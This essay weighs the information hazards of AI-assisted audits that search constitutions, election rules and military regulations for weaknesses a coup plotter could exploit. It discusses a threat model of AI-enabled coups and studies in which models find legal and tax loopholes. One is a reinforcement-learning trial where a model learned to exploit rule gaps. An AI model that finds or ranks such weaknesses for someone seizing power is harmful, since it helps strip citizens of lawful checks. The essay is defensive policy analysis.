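# Information hazards of auditing institutions for weaknesses that could help someone seize power

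## Audits of institutions for weak points, and the worry about them

An institutional audit is a systematic search for ways someone could use an institution's rules, staff or equipment to take or keep power unlawfully, or against the purpose of those rules. Law reform commissions, parliamentary inquiries, military inspectorates and teams that test voting machines have long done parts of this work. AI systems can now read the same material much faster, and a government or research group can ask one to search a whole body of law and regulation for weak points.

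Audits look for weak points in institutions so that they can be repaired. A legislature can close a gap in an emergency law once someone has pointed it out, and an election office can replace a machine it knows is faulty. A finding is one weakness that an audit reports, along with any detail and proposed repair. The same finding could also help a plotter, meaning anyone inside or outside government who would use it to seize power. A risk that arises from spreading true information is usually called an information hazard.

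### What counts as a seizure of power

Here, seizing power means taking or keeping control of a state by force, by falsifying or overriding an election, or by abusing legal procedure. The four main forms depend on different weaknesses.

In a military coup, officers use troops, or the threat of them, to remove the government, as Chile's armed forces did when they overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. The research organisation Forethought, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), counts more than 200 successful coups by soldiers or other elites between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Even attempts are rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their colleagues to do the same.

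In a self-coup, a leader who holds office lawfully shuts down or overrides the bodies that limit him. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992 when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's backing. Forethought calls this an "executive coup" and treats it as the extreme end of backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on his power.

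The losing side overturns an election by falsifying the count, blocking its certification or persuading some authority to set the result aside. President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost the election of December 2016, conceded, and rejected the result a week later. He left the country in January 2017, after neighbouring states sent in troops.

Legal abuse of procedure is the hardest to recognise while it is happening, because every step is formally legal. The standard example is the German Enabling Act of March 1933, in which the Reichstag allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliamentary approval.

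Real cases mix these forms. Fujimori needed soldiers as well as a decree, and the German police had arrested many Communist deputies before the Reichstag voted. An auditor who reads only the constitution, or only the army's regulations, will miss part of the problem.

### What an audit takes in and what comes out

The method is a form of red-teaming, in which a group thinks and acts like an adversary so that defenders learn where they are weak. Armies do this in war games, and companies hire red teams to break into their own networks. AI developers use red teams to look for ways to make a model misbehave, and Forethought wants several independent groups to test whether they can get a model to help with a coup. In an AI-run institutional audit, the model instead plays the adversary, on paper, and the institution is the target.

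An auditor would give the model four main kinds of document. The table lists general types of weakness already familiar from public debate.

| Material | A kind of weakness it may contain | A usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and constitutional text | An emergency power with no end date | Automatic expiry unless the legislature votes to renew it |
| Rules of procedure | A step in certifying an election that one official can stall | A plain duty to certify, with a deadline that a court can enforce |
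| Command regulations | Orders to armed units that need only one person's approval | A second approval from another senior official |
| Equipment reports | Voting machines that leave no paper record | Paper ballots, and a hand check of a sample after each election |

A full finding describes the weakness, who could use it, how serious it is, and how to repair it. The custodian, the body with the power to make the repair, needs all four parts. A parliament with fifty findings cannot decide which to deal with first without some idea of who could use each weakness and with what effect. Information about who could use a weakness, and with what effect, would also save a plotter the most thought.

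*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a trial of something close to this. Sadler and Sherburn, of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, wanted to know whether AI models could follow the logic of a statute well enough to find serious flaws in it. Volunteer lawyers each took a piece of real legislation they knew well, picked a clause on which much of the rest depended, and made a small, plausible-looking change that stopped the law from working properly. In one of the resulting puzzles, the lawyer narrowed definitions slightly. The new definitions still matched the ordinary meaning of the words, and a lawyer somewhat familiar with the scheme would probably have missed the change, but it legalised a range of conduct that the act should have prohibited. Each puzzle took three to ten hours of a lawyer's time.

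Each model then received the original act and the altered one, and was told to act as a strategic reviewer for Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills. The model had to identify failures, gaps or loopholes before the law took effect, explain why each one mattered, and ignore typing errors. A second AI system compared the models' answers with the lawyer's.

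The trial is narrower than an institutional audit. It covers only statutes, and Sadler and Sherburn did not ask the models who could exploit a flaw or how to fix it. They also shortened the acts to fit what the models could read at once, which may have made the flaws easier to find than in the full text of a law in force. Even so, the best of the six models, all from the first half of 2025, solved only a tenth of the puzzles. The trial does establish that the format works, since models given legislation could describe a flaw and its consequences.

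### An example: section 44 of the Australian constitution

Sadler and Sherburn explain why such flaws matter with a case that did not involve AI. Section 44(i) of the Australian constitution, in force since 1901, bars from parliament anyone who is "a subject or a citizen" of a foreign power. In June 2017 John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, asked the New Zealand authorities to search their register of citizens for two Australian senators born in New Zealand. One had given up his New Zealand citizenship, but Scott Ludlam of the Greens had not. Cameron said he had acted "as a citizen", without a political motive, according to The New Daily's *Former senator Scott Ludlam’s whistlebower has come forward* (2017).

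Ludlam had left New Zealand as a small child. According to a chronology in the High Court of Australia's papers, he left in 1973 and was naturalised as an Australian in 1989. He resigned within days of hearing from Cameron. In *Resignation of Senator Scott Ludlam*, Ludlam (2017) called the matter an avoidable oversight and said he should have checked when he first sought his party's nomination in 2006.

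Other members began to look into their family histories, and parliament referred seven cases, including that of the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, to Australia's highest court, the High Court. In *Re Canavan* (2017), the court held that the section applied even to people who had not known of their foreign citizenship, and found five of the seven ineligible. By the middle of 2018, fifteen members had lost or given up their seats, and the government had been without its majority in the lower house for a few weeks.

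Nobody in this case took or kept power against the rules, or tried to. The court applied the constitution as written, and lawful replacements filled the vacancies. Six of the seven lower-house members who had left won their seats back at by-elections, and a candidate of the same party won the seventh. Recounts gave the Senate seats to other candidates from the same party tickets. The case is useful because the public record shows what people knew about the weakness, when they knew it, and what they did.

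Accounts of the crisis tend to present it as a flaw that had lain unnoticed for more than a century. Sadler and Sherburn make it their model of a "Legal Zero-Day", a name they adapt from the software term for a flaw that the maker has had no time to fix. They set five conditions for one:

- it is a novel discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact;
- it takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official decision having to come first;
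- it comes from outside the legal system, so that a disruptive new statute does not count;
- it seriously disrupts government or some other function of society;
- it takes weeks or months to put right.

They hold that the Australian case meets all five conditions. The disruption was real, but it lasted a little over a year, not the 18 months they give. The first condition is the doubtful one. In 1981 *The Constitutional Qualifications of Members of Parliament*, a report by the Senate Standing Committee on Constitutional and Legal Affairs, recommended deleting section 44(i). Candidates would instead have declared any foreign nationality when nominated and stated that they had taken every reasonable step to give it up. The law professor George Williams, in UNSW's *Constitutional inertia has parliament stuck in the status quo* (2018), points to two more inquiries, in 1988 and 1997, that called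 for the section's repeal or revision. The 1997 committee warned that 30 or more members might be disqualified, that court challenges could take months, and that the section could make life "virtually impossible" for a government with a narrow majority.

Together, those reports contain most of an audit finding. They identify the weakness, estimate its seriousness and propose a repair. A reader could easily have worked out that anyone with a grudge against a member and access to a foreign register might exploit the weakness. The Centre for Independent Studies (2018), an Australian think tank, describes the provision as largely overlooked since the late 1990s. Lawyers had understood the rule for decades, and in 2017 Cameron added only a fact about one named senator.

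So a serious weakness was public for 36 years, and nobody repaired it or used it to bring down a government. Opponents did use it against individual politicians, most notably in 1999, when the High Court disqualified a newly elected senator who was still a British citizen. In May 2018, before the crisis was over, another parliamentary committee asked for a referendum to either repeal the section or let parliament change the rule by ordinary legislation. The Australian Government (2024) took six years to reply, and then only "noted" the recommendation because, it said, too much time had passed for a substantive answer.

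### The case for looking, and the worry

The basic argument for auditing is that defenders cannot repair weaknesses they have not found. A weakness they have missed still exists, and the first person to notice it may intend to use it.

Australia offers some support for this. In 1990 a Sydney barrister threatened to take members of parliament with dual citizenship to court, and at least nine of them gave up their foreign citizenships. In December 2017 parliament conducted a small audit of itself by publishing a register of its members' citizenship status, which led to further cases that might otherwise have surfaced at a worse moment. Sadler and Sherburn also cite New Zealand's discovery in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments. They argue that many more such flaws must exist, because human experts with little time keep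 finding them and legal systems have nothing like the automated tests that programmers run on software. That seems likely, though their examples are few and were mostly administrative mistakes. It is hard to tell from these examples how many of the undiscovered flaws would help someone seize power.

The Australian record also shows a limit of the argument. Nobody can deliberately repair a weakness without finding it, but finding it is far from enough, and the custodian may have reasons to leave it alone. Cameron alleged, in The New Daily's *‘Unspoken agreement’* (2017), that the two major parties had tacitly agreed to keep quiet about each other's ineligible members. Nobody has proved this, but the people who can fix a rule are often the people it constrains or embarrasses, and an auditor who reports only to them relies on their good faith.

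The same capability also gives rise to the worry about audits. Forethought lists "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards" among the ways AI could assist a coup or a slide into autocracy, alongside political strategy and propaganda. In its scenario, a leader with exclusive access to AI systems better than the best human experts could use them to find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on his power while keeping plausible deniability. Forethought published this forecast in April 2025, and it concerns systems well beyond those that existed then. Legal analysis is also a minor part of the report, which is mainly about AI that would replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a plotter now needs. Sadler and Sherburn describe a related danger, that someone could collect legal flaws, save them, and use several at once when a government was already in trouble.

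In both accounts the plotter searches for weaknesses himself. With an audit, the defenders do the searching and the plotter only has to read the result, which he could get through a leak, a publication or his own seat on the committee that commissioned it. The last possibility matters because a self-coup comes from inside the government, and the head of government may well be sent the audit.

It is also hard to permit defensive searches for weaknesses while forbidding offensive ones. Forethought observes that defensive and offensive uses of AI can look very similar. In software, for example, people have to find a flaw before they can patch it. Forethought recommends using powerful hacking capabilities to secure governments, AI developers and essential infrastructure before releasing them widely, with several people monitoring their use. Defenders could also go first with legal and procedural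 weaknesses, but a constitutional amendment may take years or never pass, whereas a software company can often ship a patch in days. Sadler and Sherburn were cautious even in a research setting. They say one advantage of planting flaws in altered statutes is that it avoids "the ethical issues of testing against real legal vulnerabilities".

The danger of a finding depends largely on how much it adds to what a plotter already knows. The reports on section 44 were in libraries, and a hostile reader would have learned from them roughly what any constitutional lawyer could have explained. A blueprint here means a finding detailed enough to spare a plotter work he could not easily have done himself. The questions to settle are whether audits of institutions produce blueprints and who should see their findings.

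## When a finding is an information hazard

The standard definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

A finding can be an information hazard before anyone publishes it, because the definition includes possible spread. A report in a ministry safe qualifies, since someone could leak it. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes an auditor's mistakes. If an AI system reports a loophole that doesn't exist, the report is not an information hazard, even though it may embolden a plotter or waste their time.

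Almost every correct finding meets this definition, since someone could misuse any real weakness. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but he did not try to estimate how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits. He thought the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. Calling a finding an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to withhold it.

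The catalogue is more useful for working out how a finding could help a plotter. Bostrom begins with data hazards, which come from specific facts. An equipment report might name every district that still uses voting machines without a paper record. The election ministry needs those names to decide where to send paper ballots first, but someone trying to falsify a count could use them to choose a target.

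An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An audit might find that an official whose signature on election results has always been a formality could refuse to sign. Any competent lawyer could then work out how to exploit this weakness and how to fix it.

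Attention hazards arise even when the information is already public. An adversary has to search through countless options, so pointing out the most promising ones saves him effort. An audit does this whenever it ranks its findings by seriousness. Bostrom accepts that the more effectively defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy.

A template hazard is the risk that someone copies a process or a way of organising. In an AI-run audit, the template could be the instructions to the model, the list of documents and the scheme for scoring answers. Even if a team published these without any findings, a stranger could run the same audit on another country's laws.

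A signalling hazard arises when a communication reveals something about its sender. A government that suddenly orders an audit of the garrison in its capital shows that it doubts the garrison. Secrecy can also send a signal. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. If a ministry publishes 48 of its 50 findings, readers will wonder about the other two. Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, which comes from vivid presentation and would apply to an audit written as a dramatic scenario.

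### How much detail a finding carries

Findings about the same weakness can differ greatly in detail. The table sets out a rough scale, with emergency powers as the example.

| Level of detail | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class of weakness | A kind of rule that is open to abuse | Emergency powers with no firm end date |
| Named rule | Which provision it is, what triggers it and who holds it | An entry in a public list of statutes |
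| Way of abusing it | How someone could turn the rule against its purpose | An article on what a president could do with a listed power |
| Plan | Who would act, when and with whose help | Orders ready for signature |

A finding most often becomes a blueprint when it describes how someone could abuse a rule instead of just naming the rule. Anyone with access to the law can find the rule, but working out how to abuse it requires understanding how several rules interact and how courts and officials would respond. If the rule is in a restricted document, though, naming it may be enough to give someone a blueprint.

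The reader's ability also matters. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing research makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A head of government with a legal staff is above that zone for most public law. A colonel who knows how to move troops but has never studied the constitution may be inside it, so a finding that the head of government already knows could help the colonel seize power.

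Repairing a weakness often requires less detail than exploiting it. A plotter needs a complete plan, with people willing to act, a pretext, a date and some way to deal with opposition, while whoever is protecting the institution only has to block one step the plan depends on. If an emergency power expires unless the legislature renews it, every scheme that depends on holding the power indefinitely becomes harder, including schemes the legislature never thought of.

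Sometimes, though, fixing a weakness requires details of how it could be abused. Some weaknesses arise only when several rules combine, so a drafter has to trace the abuse step by step to see which rule to change. Testing a repair may also mean trying to get around it. And a reluctant custodian may not act on a general warning, though the specific warnings about section 44 of the Australian constitution brought no repair either. The legal scholars who studied how an authoritarian party could use the constitution of the German state of Thuringia had to weigh these considerations when they decided how much to publish.

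Leaving out detail also gives only temporary protection. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a finding published without practical tools is harder for unskilled attackers to use, but often prompts further work that makes it easier to use. A plotter could now ask an AI model to do some of that work, starting from a named rule. The low scores in Sadler and Sherburn's trial came from models of early 2025, so they offer little reassurance about newer ones.

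### Three hard cases

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, publishes a list of the US president's emergency powers. It contains 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares a national emergency, and 13 more that depend on a declaration by Congress. Each entry gives the power's subject, the conditions for using it and its past uses. Readers can sort the list by how tightly the law restricts the president. That helps reformers find the powers that most need limits, but it would also help an official looking for the least restricted one.

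The Brennan Center launched the list to get the powers fixed, asking Congress to review them and warning that some had great potential for abuse. Elizabeth Goitein, who runs its programme on liberty and national security, then wrote an article that was one step more detailed. *The Alarming Scope of the President's Emergency Powers* (Goitein, 2019), published in The Atlantic's January/February issue, described how a president could abuse them.

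In February 2019, President Donald Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), no president before then had declared an emergency expressly to get around Congress in a policy dispute since the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

The list probably didn't give anyone the idea, despite the timing. The statutes were already public, Congress had counted 470 such provisions in 1973, and a president has government lawyers to look up the law. Goitein attributes the earlier lack of abuse to self-restraint. That restraint then weakened under both parties. President Joe Biden tried to cancel student debt with an emergency power in 2022, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared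 with Biden's 11 in four years. Goitein works for the organisation that published the list and has an interest in its reputation, but anyone can check the dates and counts.

Goitein worries most about disputes over powers that are not on the list. Trump said he would declare an emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., though none of the 137 listed powers covers that force. He imposed worldwide tariffs under a 1977 sanctions law that does not mention tariffs. After the 2020 election, one of his attorneys urged him to use the same law to seize voting machines. Goitein writes that Trump seriously considered this but did not do it, and that the law permits seizing property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to a foreign enemy.

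An accurate list of emergency powers helps people recognise false claims about what a president can do. *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections* (Morales-Doyle, 2026) concludes that no emergency power lets a president seize voting machines or send troops to the polls. The election lawyer Rick Hasen said that Trump was trying to make people think he had more power than he has, and that this might deter some from voting (Common Dreams, *Expert Explains the Real Danger Behind Trump's Midterm 'National Emergency' Threat*). Goitein told The Nation (2026) that in four cases involving a declared emergency, including one about the tariffs, the Supreme Court had found that the laws did not grant the powers Trump claimed.

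People who want to fix these weaknesses have also used the list. Congressional staff cited it in the briefing for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023). Congress has not yet fixed the weaknesses. In November 2026, Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urged it to begin.

The list is an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, mainly because it draws attention to particular powers. But only a president can make the declaration that makes the 137 powers available, and he hardly needs a public list to find them. The list probably provided almost no uplift, although nobody can observe what officials would have done without it.

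The government also keeps far more detailed material of its own. Presidential emergency action documents are orders and proclamations that officials draft in advance so a president can sign them as soon as a crisis begins. The Brennan Center reports that none has ever leaked or been released. A president who wants to misuse these documents still has access to them, even though they are hidden from foreign enemies and the public.

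The second case is a gap in a parliament's rules. Suppose the rules do not cover what happens when the presiding member refuses to put a motion to a vote. A list of such gaps may be more dangerous than the list of emergency powers, even though the rules are public, because a presiding member who had never thought of refusing needs only the idea, not soldiers, money or a legal staff. Shevlane and Dafoe call this property sufficiency. In the extreme case, the publication contains everything an attacker needs.

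Fixing this weakness takes at least as much detail as exploiting it. The obvious amendment would let a deputy put the motion when the presiding member refuses, and anyone who reads it will understand the gap. But many parliaments can change their own rules by a simple vote, so the dangerous period could be very short. It will last much longer if the majority expects to benefit from the gap.

The third case is a list of officers who would refuse an unlawful order. An auditor might compile one from interviews, or have a model infer it from service records and public statements. The list would be more dangerous than most findings about weaknesses, even though it describes a protection against a coup. A plotter could use it to get rid of the officers most likely to stop him and to look for allies among those left off. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard, meaning information that makes an opponent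 stronger.

The people who compile or hold the list would be at risk too. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having information makes someone a target. His example is two doctors who declined to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife. The Soviet authorities later executed them after an allegedly unrelated trial. Bostrom also warns of norm hazards, in which true information weakens a norm that depends on shared expectations. Officers decide partly on what they expect their colleagues to do, and a short list might convince them that few would refuse.

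The safest course is not to compile a list of officers who would refuse unlawful orders. Even an honest ministry has little use for one, because none of the usual fixes needs names. The ministry can require a second approval for orders to armed units, train officers to recognise unlawful orders, and protect those who refuse them without knowing who would refuse. A later government could also inherit the list, a danger Bostrom raises about state databases in general.

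### The blueprint argument in four premises

The argument for keeping findings secret depends on four premises:

1. The audit finds weaknesses that plotters would not find for themselves.
2. Knowledge of such weaknesses is what plotters lack.
3. The finding reaches them.
4. It reaches them while the weakness is still open.

If any of these conditions is false for a particular finding, keeping it secret gains nothing. If plotters would have found the weakness anyway, secrecy only prevents legislators and voters from learning about it. If a plotter's main obstacle is that the army will not follow him, a cleverer reading of the constitution does not remove that obstacle.

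A finding can reach a plotter in several ways, so secrecy is useful only when it would keep the finding from the plotter. If no plotter would read the published report, publishing it does no damage. If the plotter is the head of government who commissioned the audit, he already has the finding, and secrecy only keeps it from the people who might stop him.

The fourth premise becomes false once the custodian has repaired the weakness. This supports an embargo until then, provided someone is working on the repair. Without that condition, an embargo on section 44's weakness, begun with the Senate committee's report in 1981, would still be in force.

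The argument works only if all four premises are true, which is less likely than any one of them being true. For illustration, if each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen. But even a small chance of helping someone seize a state could justify withholding a finding if publishing it would do little good.

The answer can also differ between findings in the same audit. Suppose an audit reports that an emergency power has no end date. Lawyers have complained about this for years, so the first premise fails and there is no reason to hide the finding. The audit also reports that two restricted army regulations, read together, let one officer move armed units without a second approval. Nobody outside the army has seen both documents, so all four premises could hold until the ministry adds the missing approval. A single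 decision to publish or classify the whole report would therefore be wrong for one of the two findings.

### Weighing the plotter's gain against the defender's

The four premises concern only the plotter, so even if they all hold, publication might help defenders more than it helps him. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare the two effects. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, OpenAI's text-generating model. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the largest version and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay also argued from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too readily from that field, where disclosure often favours defence.

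Their questions about attackers overlap with much of the premises. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could understand and apply it. For defenders, they ask whether publication would reveal anything new, how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place. Software does much better than locks on the last two questions, because a patch often takes only weeks to make and can spread by automatic update. When a researcher published a flaw in 2003 in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, owners had no complete remedy short of replacing those systems.

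Weaknesses in institutions are harder to fix than those in software but easier to fix than those in locks. A single vote can change a statute for a whole country, while locks have to be replaced building by building. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that social systems are usually much harder to change than digital ones, and a legislature may not want to change the law.

The risk of publishing a weakness also depends on the kind of document it is in. The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted open-source software with military defences. Outsiders who can read a program's code help to find and fix its flaws, whereas an army that published the location of its landmines would learn little in return. Constitutions and election laws are closer to open-source software, since any lawyer can read them and propose a repair, while restricted command regulations are closer to the minefield.

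Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask which publication decision they want their whole field to adopt, rather than rely on the common arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing or that a new paper adds little to what is already in print. Under those arguments, a list of emergency powers, an article on their abuse and a more detailed sequel could each look like a small addition, even though together they moved a finding most of the way up the scale of detail. The objection has less force against the list itself, because Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account what an attacker could discover alone, and a president's lawyers could have compiled the list from the statute book.

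They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure the effects of any actual publication. They also leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security. Those benefits are large for constitutional law, because citizens who do not know the limits of an official's power cannot tell when he has exceeded them.

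## Would plotters find the same weaknesses without the audit?

An audit finding doesn't help a plotter who would have discovered the weakness anyway. He could easily have learned of a weakness like section 44 of the Australian constitution, which lawyers had discussed in print for decades. It is harder to tell whether he would find a weakness nobody has written about. That depends on the tools he can get and on how often people searching independently find the same flaw.

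### What AI models can find in law

Lawyers planted the flaws in the puzzles used in Sadler and Sherburn's trial, so a model could not look them up. The top-scoring model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, scored 10.00%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 13.50 points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 23%. OpenAI's o3 came second with 6.67%, and the other four models scored between 1.85% and 5.19%. All six intervals reach zero, so the trial cannot show which model was best.

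Sadler and Sherburn do not say how many puzzles they used, but all six percentages would fit a set of only nine, with each model trying every puzzle 10 or 30 times. They write that the models did much worse than human experts would, but they give no scores for lawyers on the same puzzles. The AI judge agreed with human graders on all 25 answers used to check it. The judge was o3, one of the six models in the trial.

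The puzzles were easier than an audit because the texts were shortened and each model had the original act next to the altered one, so it could look for the flaw among the changes. They were harder because the models had no internet access and got no credit for finding a real flaw other than the intended one. The puzzles also covered subjects such as food safety, telecommunications and copyright, so low scores are weak evidence of how well models would find flaws in emergency powers or election law, which scholars have analysed at length.

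Tax law provides more evidence, because wealthy taxpayers have long paid lawyers to look for gaps in it. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known American schemes, most of them from the tax authority's public register. For each one, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax law expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the o1-preview schemes appears to be new, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier description of it in court decisions or official documents.

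The tax authority's public notices leave out details a taxpayer would need to copy a scheme, and restoring them took at least nine hours of expert time per scheme. To test whether models could fill such gaps, the researchers removed one step from each reconstructed scheme and asked newer models, from 2025, to supply it. At best, the models' answers were fully correct in slightly more than half of cases. This was much easier than building a scheme from a public notice, because the models had the goal, the law and every other step to work from. Still, an auditor who publishes a finding with one step blacked out should not expect the omission to protect it for long.

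In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to independent discovery. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They then trained an open-weight Qwen3 model, one that anyone can download and run. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever scores well. The model had to write plans that scored as highly as possible under the rules, and nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second AI model estimated each plan's outcome. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the system added a rule to close it, so the model had to find another.

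The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed. Training was not essential, because an untrained copy given the same number of attempts found 54%. In a set of rules on drug patents, the trained model first found a gap that the US Congress closed in 2003, then a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013, and then abuses that bills still before Congress would restrict.

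The difference between 10% and 61% does not measure how much models have improved since 2025, because the two trials set different tasks and Liu and colleagues allowed many attempts. Their loopholes also came from news reports, forums and policy documents, which the model may have read in training. Memory cannot fully explain the result, because the models also found more than half of the loopholes planted in rules for invented worlds, although human reviewers had made sure those loopholes could be found.

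The trial suggests that a plotter with a free model could reproduce much of what reformers already discuss about well-known kinds of weakness. It gives less guidance about new kinds. After near-duplicates were removed, about 13% of the trained model's strategies on the historical rules matched no known loophole. Another AI model rated their feasibility, and Liu and colleagues say human experts would have to check any such proposal before anyone relied on it.

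They did not test the leading closed models, so their trial cannot show how well the strongest systems of 2026 find legal loopholes. Tests of ordinary legal work suggest that models still found law difficult. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. In the written test, every model wrote fluently but scored zero for its use of legal provisions. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. Even with a search tool, the large providers' models scored only 0.46 to 0.66 out of 1 for citing the same sections as the court. The strongest models have probably improved at finding loopholes since mid-2025, as they have at most things, but none of these newer tests repeats the statute puzzles or the tax schemes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

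### Software flaws are easier to confirm

AI systems have a much better record with software. *SWE-Test* (2026) reports that in early 2026 an AI agent found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code more than five million times without flagging it. The agents in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) found 39 unknown flaws in Windows components, which the researchers reported to Microsoft.

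The largest effort was Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their own and open-source software. The model was much better at finding flaws than anything then publicly available. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that its partners identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month.

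In software, a model can test whether the flaws it finds are real. Mythos Preview reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guess and returns a working attack. Models that only read code do much worse. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that eight models raised many false alarms when they read source code, and that the researchers needed a separate program to confirm each flaw.

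Nobody can test a suspected weakness in a constitution on a separate machine, as they can with software. A model's conclusion that an official could lawfully refuse to certify an election result remains an opinion until a court rules on it or the official tries to refuse.

Formal logic is a partial exception. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a known inconsistency in the US tax code. The model succeeded with only one of three ways of asking, but a logic program could check for the inconsistency reliably once the provisions had a formal translation. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) takes a similar approach, translating tax law into a formal language that planning software can search. The translation is laborious, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues doubt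 that it would scale to all of tax law. Logic can also show only that a text permits a move, not whether judges will accept it or soldiers will obey the order that follows.

AI models are poor substitutes for such a check. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each of their 36 schemes so that it was certain to fail, then asked three leading models whether the altered scheme was at least arguable. A competent tax lawyer would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20, sometimes after assuming facts they hadn't been given.

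An audit could help a plotter even if it contains nothing his own AI model could not have suggested. The model might give him fifty possible gaps, many of them imaginary, and he would need good lawyers to sort them. Asking lawyers which gap would best let him take over the government is risky, because one of them may report him. An audit that experts have already checked would spare him the work and the risk. An unchecked list from a model would help him much less, because he could generate a similar one himself.

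False findings also do more harm to plotters than to defenders. A colonel who moves troops relying on a mistaken legal argument may go to prison, whereas a legislature that clarifies a doubtful clause spends some parliamentary time and doesn't have to prove that anyone could have abused it.

That risk is a weaker deterrent for a plotter in high office. Tax advisers distinguish schemes that are legally correct from those that are only arguable, because an arguable scheme may avoid penalties even if a court would reject it. A president may likewise need only an arguable reading of his powers if he can act on it for months before a court rules. Both a model and his legal staff can already supply arguments of that quality.

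### How often separate searchers find the same flaw

Security researchers measure how often a second party independently finds the same software flaw, which is called rediscovery or collision. This rate matters to governments that keep flaws secret for spying, because leaving a flaw unfixed is dangerous if others will soon find it. Two studies from 2017 produced quite different rates.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) covering 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. For shorter and longer periods, the news site CyberScoop gives RAND's figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

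In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of the flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, while OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. An earlier version of the paper had put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, but the researchers lowered it after finding that Google's testing system had generated some of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome records.

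| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200 in a private collection, with working exploits | More than 2,600, mostly of high or critical severity, in software makers' records |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party reports the flaw before the public learns of it |
| Main result | 5.7% after a year | 12.7% overall |

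Herr and Schneier (2017) point out in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that the two studies answer different questions. Ablon and Bogart measured how quickly a secret stockpile loses its value as the public learns of its contents. Herr and colleagues measured how often a second party finds a flaw while the first report is still private. The searchers probably differed too. Many people search the same popular browsers for flaws to earn rewards, often with the same tools, while the private collection came from specialists who may have looked where few others did.

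Both methods miss anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet, as a plotter would, so the true rates of rediscovery are likely higher than either study found.

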